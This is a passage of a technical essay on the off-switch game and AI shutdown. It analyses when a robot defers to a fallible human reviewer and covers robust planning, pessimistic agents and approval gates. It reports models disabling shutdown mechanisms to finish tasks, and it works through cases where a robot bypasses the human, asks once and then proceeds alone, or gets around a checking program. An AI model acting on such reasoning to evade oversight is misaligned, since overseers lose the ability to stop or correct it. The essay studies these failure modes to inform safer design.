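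where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point under it. The table gives the incentive for $m = 3$. The top row is close to the running example with $p = 0.65$, where the plan's value has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 9.5.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Alice never errs | Alice's error has a standard deviation of 5 |
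|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.37 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | −0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.82 |

Benavoli and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the human never errs, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human sometimes errs, deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain, unless it values the two options equally, and an uncertain robot has to compare the payoffs. In the right-hand column, the incentive changes sign at a standard deviation of about 4.2.

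This means that a robot can learn enough to stop deferring. Each comparison Alice sends tends to reduce the robot's uncertainty, and if she sometimes errs, the robot will eventually estimate that it would do better to stop asking her.

Penalizing the robot for asking makes this happen sooner. Benavoli and colleagues penalize every message and add a further penalty if the robot defers. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a human who never errs. An uncertain robot defers only if its incentive to do so is at least as large as the extra penalty. If Alice never errs, it would accept an extra penalty of up to 2.67 in the top row but only 0.0004 in the third. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalize communication.

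They set the charge for asking as a fraction of the absolute value of the status quo's utility, because utilities learned from comparisons have no natural unit. But these utilities also have no natural zero, so adding the same constant to all of them changes the charge without changing any of the human's choices. If the status quo has utility 0, as in the original game, the charge is 0.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to see how robots with limited computing power would behave. In each one, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it and calculated the robot's best move in four ways. One version kept only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to an ordinary neural network. Two approximated the full belief with a bell curve, one using the Laplace approximation and the other expectation propagation. The last sampled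 from the exact, lopsided distribution.

The robot that kept only a point estimate never deferred. This was inevitable because it treated its estimate as certain and the human as fallible, as in the bottom row of the table. The other three made similar decisions, and the one that sampled came closest to the optimum. This partly eases Neth's worry that exact updating is intractable, since approximations that take little compute did nearly as well here. However, the model assumes that the robot starts with the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

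How the robot chooses a plan also affects whether it has a reason to ask the human. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) compare a robot that looks for the largest expected improvement with a "corporate" one that looks for the plan most likely to be approved. Suppose one plan is certain to be better than the status quo by 1, and another has an expected advantage of 3 with a standard deviation of 10. A faultless human would approve the safe plan every time and the risky one 62% of the time, so the corporate robot proposes the safe plan and gains nothing by asking her. The other robot proposes the risky plan, because its expected advantage is about 5.67 if she can veto it. Without her veto it would be 3, so the robot gains 2.67 by asking.

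### When Alice cannot tell two options apart

The human in these results always names one option. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who answers "either" when the options are too close for her to tell apart. When she does, they assign deferring a set of two payoffs, the value of the plan and the value of the status quo, each minus a penalty for her imprecise answer.

Suppose a booking is worth 10 with probability 0.4, 4 with probability 0.5 and −10 with probability 0.1, and the status quo is worth 0. Booking at once has an expected value of 5, and deferring to a faultless Alice would have an expected value of 6. Now suppose she can't distinguish options whose values differ by 5 or less, and the penalty is 1. She approves the excellent booking, rejects the bad one and says "either" to the middling one. Deferring then has an expected value of 5.5 if "either" leads to the booking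 and 3.5 if it leads to the status quo.

Whether the robot should defer now depends on how it compares a set of values with a single value. Benavoli and colleagues give two criteria, which they link to maximality and E-admissibility. Under the strict criterion, deferring is optimal only if its worst value is at least as high as the value of either alternative. Deferring fails this test because its worst value, 3.5, is less than 5. Under the lenient criterion, only its best value has to be that high, and deferring passes because its best value is 5.5.

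They interpret a robot that doesn't find deferring optimal as one that disables its off switch. But failing the strict test doesn't mean acting is better, since 5 lies between 3.5 and 5.5. A designer who wants the robot to defer unless acting is clearly better should therefore use the lenient criterion.

Even the lenient criterion depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 3, the two values fall to 4.5 and 2.5, and deferring fails both tests. In the model, the penalty can be anything up to the limit of what Alice can distinguish, which is 5 here, and her choices don't determine its size.

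A designer could avoid the set by deciding in advance whether "either" counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as approval, deferring is worth 6 without a penalty, and the robot asks. Counting it as refusal sounds safer, but deferring is then worth only 4, and the robot books without asking.

The results for a human who never errs stay the same. If the robot is certain of her utilities, it never defers when she can't tell the options apart, but it loses nothing by deferring when she can tell them apart. Benavoli and colleagues summarize their results by saying that a robot needs uncertainty to defer to an imperfect human, which is therefore a little too strong for this version of the game.

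### What happens when she has to choose anyway

Alice may also be unable to rank two hotels that she can easily tell apart. In the later paper, Benavoli and colleagues represent this with several utility functions, one for each thing she cares about. If a booking is better than the status quo by 5 for comfort and worse by 4 for price, she may consider them incomparable. If she merely couldn't tell them apart, a large enough improvement would let her rank them, but when they are incomparable, she may remain unable to rank them however much the comfort improves, as long as the price is still worse.

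Suppose the robot makes her choose. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she weighs comfort against price, but that the weights vary a little each time. If her weight on comfort averages one half with a standard deviation of 0.1, she approves the booking when the weight is above 4/9 and rejects it the other 29% or so of the time. She would always approve a booking that was better on both counts, so her choices vary only when comfort and price conflict.

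A robot that assumes she has a single utility function interprets these changes as mistakes. At her average weights, the booking is better by 0.5, so a robot that is certain of this average values acting at 0.5 and deferring at about 0.36. It therefore books without asking, even though she might want a say. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a rational person to choose in this way makes her look like someone who errs at random and whose errors are largest where her goals conflict.

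They think this is already a problem for language models. Developers commonly train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The people usually have to pick one answer, even when their criteria conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of helpfulness conflicting with harmlessness.

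The standard statistical models are poorly suited to representing such conflicts. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people's preferences can form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Alice might prefer hotel A to B for its comfort, B to C for its price and C to A for its location. A model with one utility function has to treat at least one of these choices as an error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common approach that gives each annotator a "rationality" parameter. Someone whose goals conflict could then appear less rational than someone who cares about only one thing.

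In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators can give inconsistent answers even without conflicting goals, because they sometimes have no opinion or react to the wording or order of the options. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also think many comparisons, especially between clearly better and worse answers, reflect stable preferences. Benavoli and colleagues' claim that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" therefore seems too sweeping, though forced choices could still mislead a robot about the hard cases.

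An "I can't choose" button would help, but people would press it for different reasons. Suppose Alice presses it when a robot asks her to choose between two hotels. If she has no opinion, the robot can pick either one. If her goals conflict, picking for her would resolve a conflict that she hasn't resolved herself. The robot would need to ask her why she can't choose.

### Learning several utilities at once

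A robot can learn both from definite choices and from cases where the human can't choose. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) had already developed such a method in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*. The later paper on AI safety gives an example with two hidden utility functions. The human rejects option 2.8 in favor of 6.8, which is better on both functions, but keeps both 5.2 and 6.8, because 6.8 is slightly better on one function (9.47 against 9.1) and much worse on the other (3.05 against 8.88). From 100 such choices, the robot learns how each function orders the options, but again not how strong the preferences are.

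Benavoli and colleagues then repeat their analysis with a payoff on each scale. One option *dominates* another if it is better on every scale. They find that deferring to a human who never errs is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human errs, deferring is always dominated when the robot is certain, but only in some cases when it is uncertain. They conclude that letting people decline to choose restores the original guarantee.

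The restored guarantee still lets the robot carry out a plan that it knows Alice would reject. In the model, Alice keeps the status quo unless the plan is better on every scale. Suppose the robot knows that a booking is better than the status quo by 5 for comfort and worse by 4 for price. Alice would reject the booking, so deferring to her is worth 0 on both scales. Neither acting nor deferring dominates the other, so the robot may do either.

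An uncertain robot can even have a reason to act without deferring to Alice when it knows she would refuse. Suppose the booking is equally likely to be better by 5 for comfort and worse by 4 for price, or the other way round. Alice would keep the status quo in both cases, so deferring is worth 0 on each scale. Acting is worth 0.5 on average on each scale, so it dominates deferring.

This can also happen with the bell-curve beliefs that Benavoli and colleagues use. If the robot expects an improvement of 3 on each of two independent scales, with a standard deviation of 3, acting is worth 3 on each scale and deferring only about 2.7. Their proof considers each scale separately, and they say the result holds where one option is better than the other on every scale. The proof doesn't cover a robot that averages over cases where the human can't choose. A designer could prevent the problem by letting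 the robot act without asking only if its plan dominates in every possible case, not just on average.

The example shows that a robot need not defer more often when a person has several utilities. It depends on whether the robot is unsure how good the plan is or unsure which of Alice's goals the plan serves. Benavoli and colleagues expect more deferral because several utility functions are harder to learn than one and leave the robot more uncertain.

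### One belief about several utilities

These robots have imprecise utilities but precise beliefs. Each has a single probability distribution over what Alice's utility functions might be and updates it by Bayes' theorem. The mathematics is similar to that of a credal set, because in both cases an option has several values and no single ranking. But evidence can narrow a credal set to one distribution, whereas it cannot remove a conflict between comfort and price if that conflict is part of what Alice wants.

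Benavoli and colleagues use this distinction to answer Neth's objection that the evidence may not justify precise probabilities. They reply that a robot can use precise probabilities to learn imprecise preferences, and that the unrealistic assumption is that people have a single precise utility function. This is a good answer to the charge that Bayesian robots can't represent indecisive people, but it leaves open which prior the robot should start from, and that was the point of Neth's objection.

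The choice of prior can determine whether the robot defers. With an expected advantage of 3 and a human whose error has a standard deviation of 5, the incentive to defer was 2.26 when the standard deviation of the robot's belief was 10, and −0.37 when it was 3. If the evidence doesn't settle which belief is right, the robot might keep both in a credal set. Acting is worth 3 under either distribution, while deferring is worth 5.26 under the wider one and 2.63 under the narrower one. A maxmin robot therefore acts without asking, while E-admissibility permits either choice. Letting Alice decline to choose doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from the robot's beliefs, not her preferences.

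### Putting shutdown ahead of the task

The later paper also proposes a way to make a robot obey a shutdown command whatever it believes about the task. The *shutdown problem* is to design a machine that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause the command, and otherwise does its job well. Benavoli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which language models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

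Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot's reward for being on or off has to depend on the human's command, so that the robot gets it for being off when told to shut down and for being on when told to continue. A fixed preference for either state doesn't work. Suppose the robot can gain up to 10 from a task. It will always accept shutdown only if being off is worth more than 10, but then it will also shut itself down when nobody has asked. The proof assumes that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task.

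They doubt that a robot would reliably learn this from examples. If the data don't record whether the human had given a command, the robot will learn to prefer whichever state people chose more often. The designer could instead build in the reward for obedience, but would have to choose its size. If the reward is 50 and each task is worth up to 10, a robot with six tasks left could gain 60 by blocking its shutdown. An infinite reward would make all obedient options infinitely valuable, so the robot couldn't tell a good booking from a bad one.

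Their solution is a *lexicographic* utility. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the command, and considers the task only if they tie on compliance. No number of completed tasks can then outweigh disobedience, and an obedient robot can still tell which booking is better.

Strict priority becomes a problem when a robot cannot be certain of complying. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command largely avoids this problem, since the command is clear and people can plan for its consequences.

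But in their model, the robot directly chooses whether to be on or off, which leaves out the risk that a command might fail to arrive. A real robot might have to choose between a plan with a 99.90% chance of receiving Alice's command and one with a 99.91% chance. If it ranks plans by the probability of compliance, it will choose the second however much worse it is for the task, and it may spend all its time protecting its communication link to Alice. The designer could tell it to ignore small differences, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience is acceptable.

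The proposal also depends on the robot being safe when it is off. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an airplane's autopilot, which people can switch off because a qualified pilot is on board. If no one can take over, the system needs another safe state to fall back on. The robot would also give a command from an intruder using Alice's account the same priority as one from Alice.

Strict priority doesn't make the robot ask Alice first, either. When $p$ was 0.6 and Alice's error rate was between 0.3 and 0.7, the maxmin robot preferred to book without consulting her. With a lexicographic utility, it would still book without asking if no shutdown command had arrived. Alice could stop it only if she found out about the booking in time.

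She would gain a robot whose obedience to a shutdown command no longer depended on its estimates of the plan or of her judgment. Carey's faulty robot bypassed its hard-coded shutdown module because its goal gave it a reason to. A robot that put compliance first would have no such reason, as long as its designers had managed to give it that preference. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to instill that preference in practice. Their model also leaves out time, and they note Thornley's point that an agent that plans ahead may accept a loss now to influence the shutdown button later.

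## Planning over many steps against the worst case

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a robot that works for someone over weeks or months has to decide repeatedly whether to defer. The human's mistakes can then accumulate, and the robot needs a way to apply the worst case to a sequence of steps.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Planners usually solve it backward, starting with the values of the final states. They then value each earlier state by its best action, counting both the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. The formula for this is the *Bellman equation*.

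In a *robust Markov decision process*, each state and action has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single distribution. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that under a certain condition, the best achievable worst-case values satisfy

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_p\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps already taken, $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. The equation applies maxmin at every step, using worst-case values for later states. Iyengar describes this as a game in which the planner chooses a policy, then an adversary who has seen the policy chooses the probabilities under which it does worst.

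The condition is *rectangularity*, which means that the probabilities the adversary picks at one step don't restrict what it can pick at another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compares this to an ordinary rectangle, where any allowed horizontal position can go with any allowed vertical one. Without rectangularity, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and finding that policy is NP-hard in general, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Rectangularity usually makes the problem manageable. In Iyengar's experiments, each round of the robust calculation took about twice as long as a round of the ordinary one.

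Rectangularity can apply to states only, or to actions as well. If it applies only to states, the adversary picks one set of probabilities for all the actions in a state. If it applies to actions too, the adversary can pick a different distribution for each action, and *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that the worst case can then be found separately for each state and action. This difference determines whether tossing a coin helps. The robot that couldn't choose between the sea and the mountains could guarantee an expected payoff of 1 with a coin, because Alice's preference was the same whichever trip it booked. If the adversary can assume a different preference for each trip, the coin guarantees only −1.5, and the robot switches itself off.

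### Consistency and its cost in caution

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, whenever it would prefer one plan to another no matter what news it received, it also prefers that plan before the news arrives. Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002) proves that, given some standard axioms, a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of distributions is rectangular and it conditions every distribution in the set on what it learns. A maxmin robot with such a set has no reason to avoid Alice's answer, unlike the earlier robot that would have accepted a loss to avoid hearing it.

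If a designer's set isn't rectangular, the designer can enlarge it until it is. Epstein and Schneider show that a smallest rectangular enlargement always exists, but it can go well beyond what the evidence supports. Their example adds a step to Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose that between 15 and 45 are black, and that the agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before it learns the exact color.

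Before learning anything about the ball, a maxmin agent prefers to bet on "black or yellow", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, because the probability of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/2. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, the lowest probability is 2/5 for red and 1/3 for black, so it would rather have bet on "red or yellow". If it learns that the ball is yellow, it is indifferent, because both bets win. The agent's first preference therefore conflicts with its later one.

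The enlarged set removes the conflict by combining the chance of yellow from one possible urn with the chance of red from another. The probability of red then ranges from 20% to 56%, as if the urn held between 18 and 50 red balls, even though the agent knows it holds 30. The lowest probability of "black or yellow" is now 4/9, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start. Iyengar discusses the same urn and calls the result a "very counterintuitive prior".

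Enlarging the set had a similar cost for the earlier robot that avoided Alice's answer, because the robot then switched itself off.

Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency can be a problem in a case like the urn, but they find it natural in the many settings where people describe their uncertainty one step at a time, as economists often do when modeling markets. They also point out that rectangularity depends on what the agent learns and when. The urn's original set is already rectangular for an agent that first learns whether the ball is red. So if a designer adds or moves a review in Alice's schedule, a robot that has to stay consistent may need a different set of probabilities.

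Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose again each time the robot returns to a state. Iyengar calls this a dynamic adversary and contrasts it with a static one, which has to keep its first choice. A dynamic adversary is a reasonable model of a reviewer whose attention varies from hour to hour, while a static one is closer to a reviewer with a stable but unknown error rate. A robot facing a static adversary can learn from Alice's record, but if her error rate can change at every review, 14 correct judgments in a row don't limit how high it could be at the next review. Both adversaries produce the same worst case for any policy that always does the same thing in the same state, so the distinction matters only for robots that adapt.

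### A ten-step project

Suppose the robot has a ten-step project. Each step is worth +1 if the project is good and −1 if it is bad, and the robot doesn't see the payoffs until the end. Alice reviews each step before the robot carries it out, and each review has an independent probability $e$ of being wrong. If she refuses a step, she switches the robot off permanently.

Let $V_k$ be the value of deferring when $k$ steps of a good project remain. The next step goes ahead with probability $1-e$, in which case the robot gains 1 and continues, so

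$$V_k = (1-e)(1 + V_{k-1}), \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

With an error rate of 0.1, this gives 0.9 for one step, 1.71 for two and 5.86 for ten. With an error rate of 0.02, it gives 8.96 for ten. A good ten-step project has an 82% chance of finishing if Alice errs 2% of the time, but only a 35% chance if she errs 10% of the time. A bad project does little harm in either case, because each step has to pass another review.

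| Policy | Good project | Bad project | Value if $p$ = 0.75 | Acting is better if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 10 | −10 | 5 | – |
| Defer, $e$ = 0.02 | 8.96 | −0.02 | 6.72 | 0.906 |
| Defer, $e$ = 0.06 | 7.23 | −0.06 | 5.41 | 0.782 |
| Defer, $e$ = 0.1 | 5.86 | −0.11 | 4.37 | 0.705 |

In the one-step game, the robot would act alone only if $p$ was above 0.98 for an error rate of 0.02, or above 0.9 for an error rate of 0.1. The thresholds are lower here because a single wrong refusal loses all the remaining steps. If a refusal cancelled only the step under review, the thresholds would be 0.98 and 0.9 again. The robot therefore has less reason to bypass the switch when a shutdown is easy to reverse.

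Repeated review also makes the robot less likely to switch itself off. With an error rate of 0.1, it prefers being off to deferring only if $p$ is below about 0.02, compared with 0.1 in the one-step game.

Suppose the robot knows $p$ but thinks Alice's error rate could be anything from 0.02 to 0.1. Deferring is worth least at the highest rate, so a maxmin robot uses the threshold for 0.1, which is 0.705. If $p$ is 0.75, it acts alone, whereas a robot that assumed the midpoint, 0.06, would defer.

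In the maxmin robot's worst case, Alice's error rate is high at all ten reviews. Grand-Clément also covers sets that aren't rectangular, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how often the probabilities can depart from their usual values. Suppose Alice's error rate is 0.02 except at one review, where it could be 0.1. The higher rate does the most damage at the first review, because a mistake there loses the whole project. A good project is then worth 8.23 and the threshold rises to 0.848, so at $p = 0.75$ the maxmin robot defers to Alice, whereas the extra caution that comes with rectangularity had made it bypass her.

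The robot may also be free to stop asking partway through. If $p$ is 0.75, Alice's approval of the first step raises $p$ to at least 0.96, even with an error rate of 0.1. By asking once and then finishing the project alone, the robot can expect at least 6.5, more than it gets by acting alone from the start or by deferring throughout. A maxmin robot would therefore choose this plan, which gives Alice no say over the other nine steps.

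### An agent whose pessimism makes it ask

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that asks for help because it is pessimistic. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and to many models of how its mentor behaves. The mentor can be a person or a program that people already know is safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

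- It goes through its world-models from the most to the least probable until they cover a chosen share of its total probability, such as 95%.
- It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward under those models is highest. That reward is its pessimistic value.
- It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world.
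- It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove a safety guarantee for any event that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity can recognize. By raising the share of probability that the worst case covers, designers can make it as unlikely as they like that an action chosen by the agent, rather than by the mentor, will be the first to cause the event.

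The proof uses a world-model that matches reality until the event happens and predicts zero reward afterward. Before the event, no observation can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account. The designers don't need to be able to describe the event, or even to have thought of it.

The guarantees hold only if the true world is among the agent's models, the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models, and the mentor is available whenever the agent asks. She doesn't have to be competent, but the guarantees don't cover disasters she causes herself. The full calculation is intractable except with very simple models, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

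This agent asks for help because it values its own plans under the worst of many models but values the mentor's policy under one drawn at random, which is usually less pessimistic. If it used the worst case for both, it would hardly ever ask. It can carry out any deterministic policy itself, including the mentor's, and it has already chosen the one with the best worst case, so the mentor's policy could never have a higher worst-case value than its own. The agent would then hand over control only when its pessimistic value was zero.

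Given the safety guarantee, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not disable the off switch, because doing so for the first time is unprecedented. But obeying a shutdown command for the first time is also unprecedented, so the agent might avoid that too. A designer would therefore want the mentor to demonstrate obedience early, while the agent still asks for help often.

Cohen and Hutter also criticize Iyengar-style robust planning because it assumes that the planner already knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. An agent could learn these only by visiting every state, including the disastrous ones it is supposed to avoid.

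### Worst-case planning over what the designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case planning to uncertainty about the robot's goal. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass, but forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

Their robot treats the function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. It considers a possible goal more probable if the function would produce good results by that goal in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so goals that differ only about lava fit the evidence equally well. The robot then samples possible goals and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

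In simulations where 5% of the ground was lava, this robot entered it less often than one that followed the written function literally. It did so even without a sensor for lava, although the task was much harder when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and they assume that Alice is good at writing reward functions for the environments she has in mind. Nobody supervises the robot once it sets off, so it never has to judge whether to trust a human's intervention.

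The robot can look for the worst goal once for the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two kinds of terrain, worth 3 and −1 under one goal and −1 and 3 under the other. The whole route is worth 2 under either goal, but a robot that assumes the worst at each step values it at −2 and stays where it is. Like a rectangular set, the step-by-step version combines possibilities that can't all be true, but it worked better in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the robot sampled only a few goals, and a single goal in the sample was unlikely to show the danger of every kind of terrain.

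The result also depends on what the robot treats as certain. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect an ordinary planner, but adding a different constant under each possible goal can change which option has the best worst case. If the designer gives the starting position the same value under every goal, a very uncertain robot stays there. In the experiments, fixing the value of the average outcome from the training environment worked better. The original off-switch game similarly fixes the value of being off at 0.

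Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward, but the agent can't tell which is which. No learning method can do well here without outside help or prior knowledge.

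Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and checks each action the algorithm recommends. If the mentor has chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation before, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what she would do. It also asks at random from time to time so that the algorithm keeps improving.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps grows, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the proportion of steps at which it asks. Over $T$ steps, both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as

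$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent taking a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions with one dimension but more than 500,000 with ten. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem.

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, because the agent's results are compared with hers. But she has to be available at every step and always give the same answer in the same situation. She can therefore have a consistent bias, but she can't sometimes press the wrong button, as Alice does in the ten-step project. The agent never estimates whether following her is worthwhile, so doubts about her judgment can't make it bypass her. It stops asking her only as situations become familiar.

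When no mentor is available, an agent can do nothing instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses at each step between abstaining and following a standard policy. An agent that always acts on the first step, whatever it sees, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn where acting would help. Plaut's method does well when situations are drawn independently from the same source, though it too works best with few dimensions.

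### Approval before irreversible steps

Developers of AI agents often use simpler rules. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that an early irreversible step is especially risky because it limits all later corrections, and that an unchecked assumption at step two can affect everything the agent does afterward. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent consults a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. The rule doesn't depend on the person's error rate, so an agent that follows it will ask before an irreversible action even if it thinks the person is likely to be wrong.

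Her error rate can rise with the number of requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. It recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocking dangerous ones, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person about the rest.

Even if Alice approved steps reflexively, the robot in the ten-step project wouldn't bypass her, because only wrong refusals favor acting alone, as in the one-step game. If she approved every good step and half of the bad ones, deferring would still be worth 7.25 at $p = 0.75$, compared with 5 for acting alone. If she approved everything, both would be worth 5, so the robot would have no reason to stop asking, but her reviews would no longer stop any bad steps.

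*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) puts the check outside the planner. A language model or any other planner proposes actions, and a separate program decides whether to carry them out. The program allows an irreversible action only if physical measurements confirm that its preconditions hold, and a restricted action only after observing that permission was granted. A theorem guarantees this for any planner, including one that invents facts or falsely reports that a task is finished.

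The guarantee assumes that the measurements are sound and that every action goes through the program. The theorem covers only whether permission was given, so it doesn't depend on the good judgment of whoever grants it. For the same reason, the planner's attitude to ambiguity has no effect on whether a restricted action needs permission. As with Carey's shutdown module, the guarantee would not hold if the planner found a way around the program.

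### What the worst case covers

In the ten-step project, the robot's choice can depend on which estimates it is pessimistic about. Suppose its best guesses are 0.75 for $p$ and 0.06 for Alice's error rate, but $p$ could be as low as 0.6 and her error rate as high as 0.1. The table shows what happens when the robot replaces one or both of its best guesses with the worst case.

| The worst case covers | $p$ | $e$ | Act alone | Defer | Choice |
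|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.06 | 5 | 5.41 | Defer |
| The robot's own plan | 0.6 | 0.06 | 2 | 4.31 | Defer |
| Alice's reviews | 0.75 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.37 | Act |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.47 | Defer |

As in the one-step example, pessimism about the plan raises the incentive to defer, here from about 0.4 to 2.3, and pessimism about Alice makes it negative. When the worst case covers both, the result depends on how low $p$ could be. If $p$ could be no lower than 0.72, acting alone would be worth at least 4.4 and deferring at least 4.19, so the robot would bypass her.

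This explains why the maxmin robot differs from the designs that ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about its own plans but not about its mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't question whether its mentor is worth following, and the lunar program requires permission whatever the planner believes. A robot using inverse reward design has no one to defer to, so pessimism can only make it keep to what it knows.

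A designer can therefore get more deference by leaving Alice's mistakes out of the worst case, but the robot will then follow her even when she is much less reliable than it assumes. If $p$ is 0.75 and her error rate is really 0.3, deferring throughout is worth 1.6, compared with 5 for acting alone. Most of that loss comes from good projects that she stops by mistake. The average harm from a bad project is about 0.4, compared with 10 if the robot acts alone, so a designer who cares mainly about preventing harm may accept the loss.
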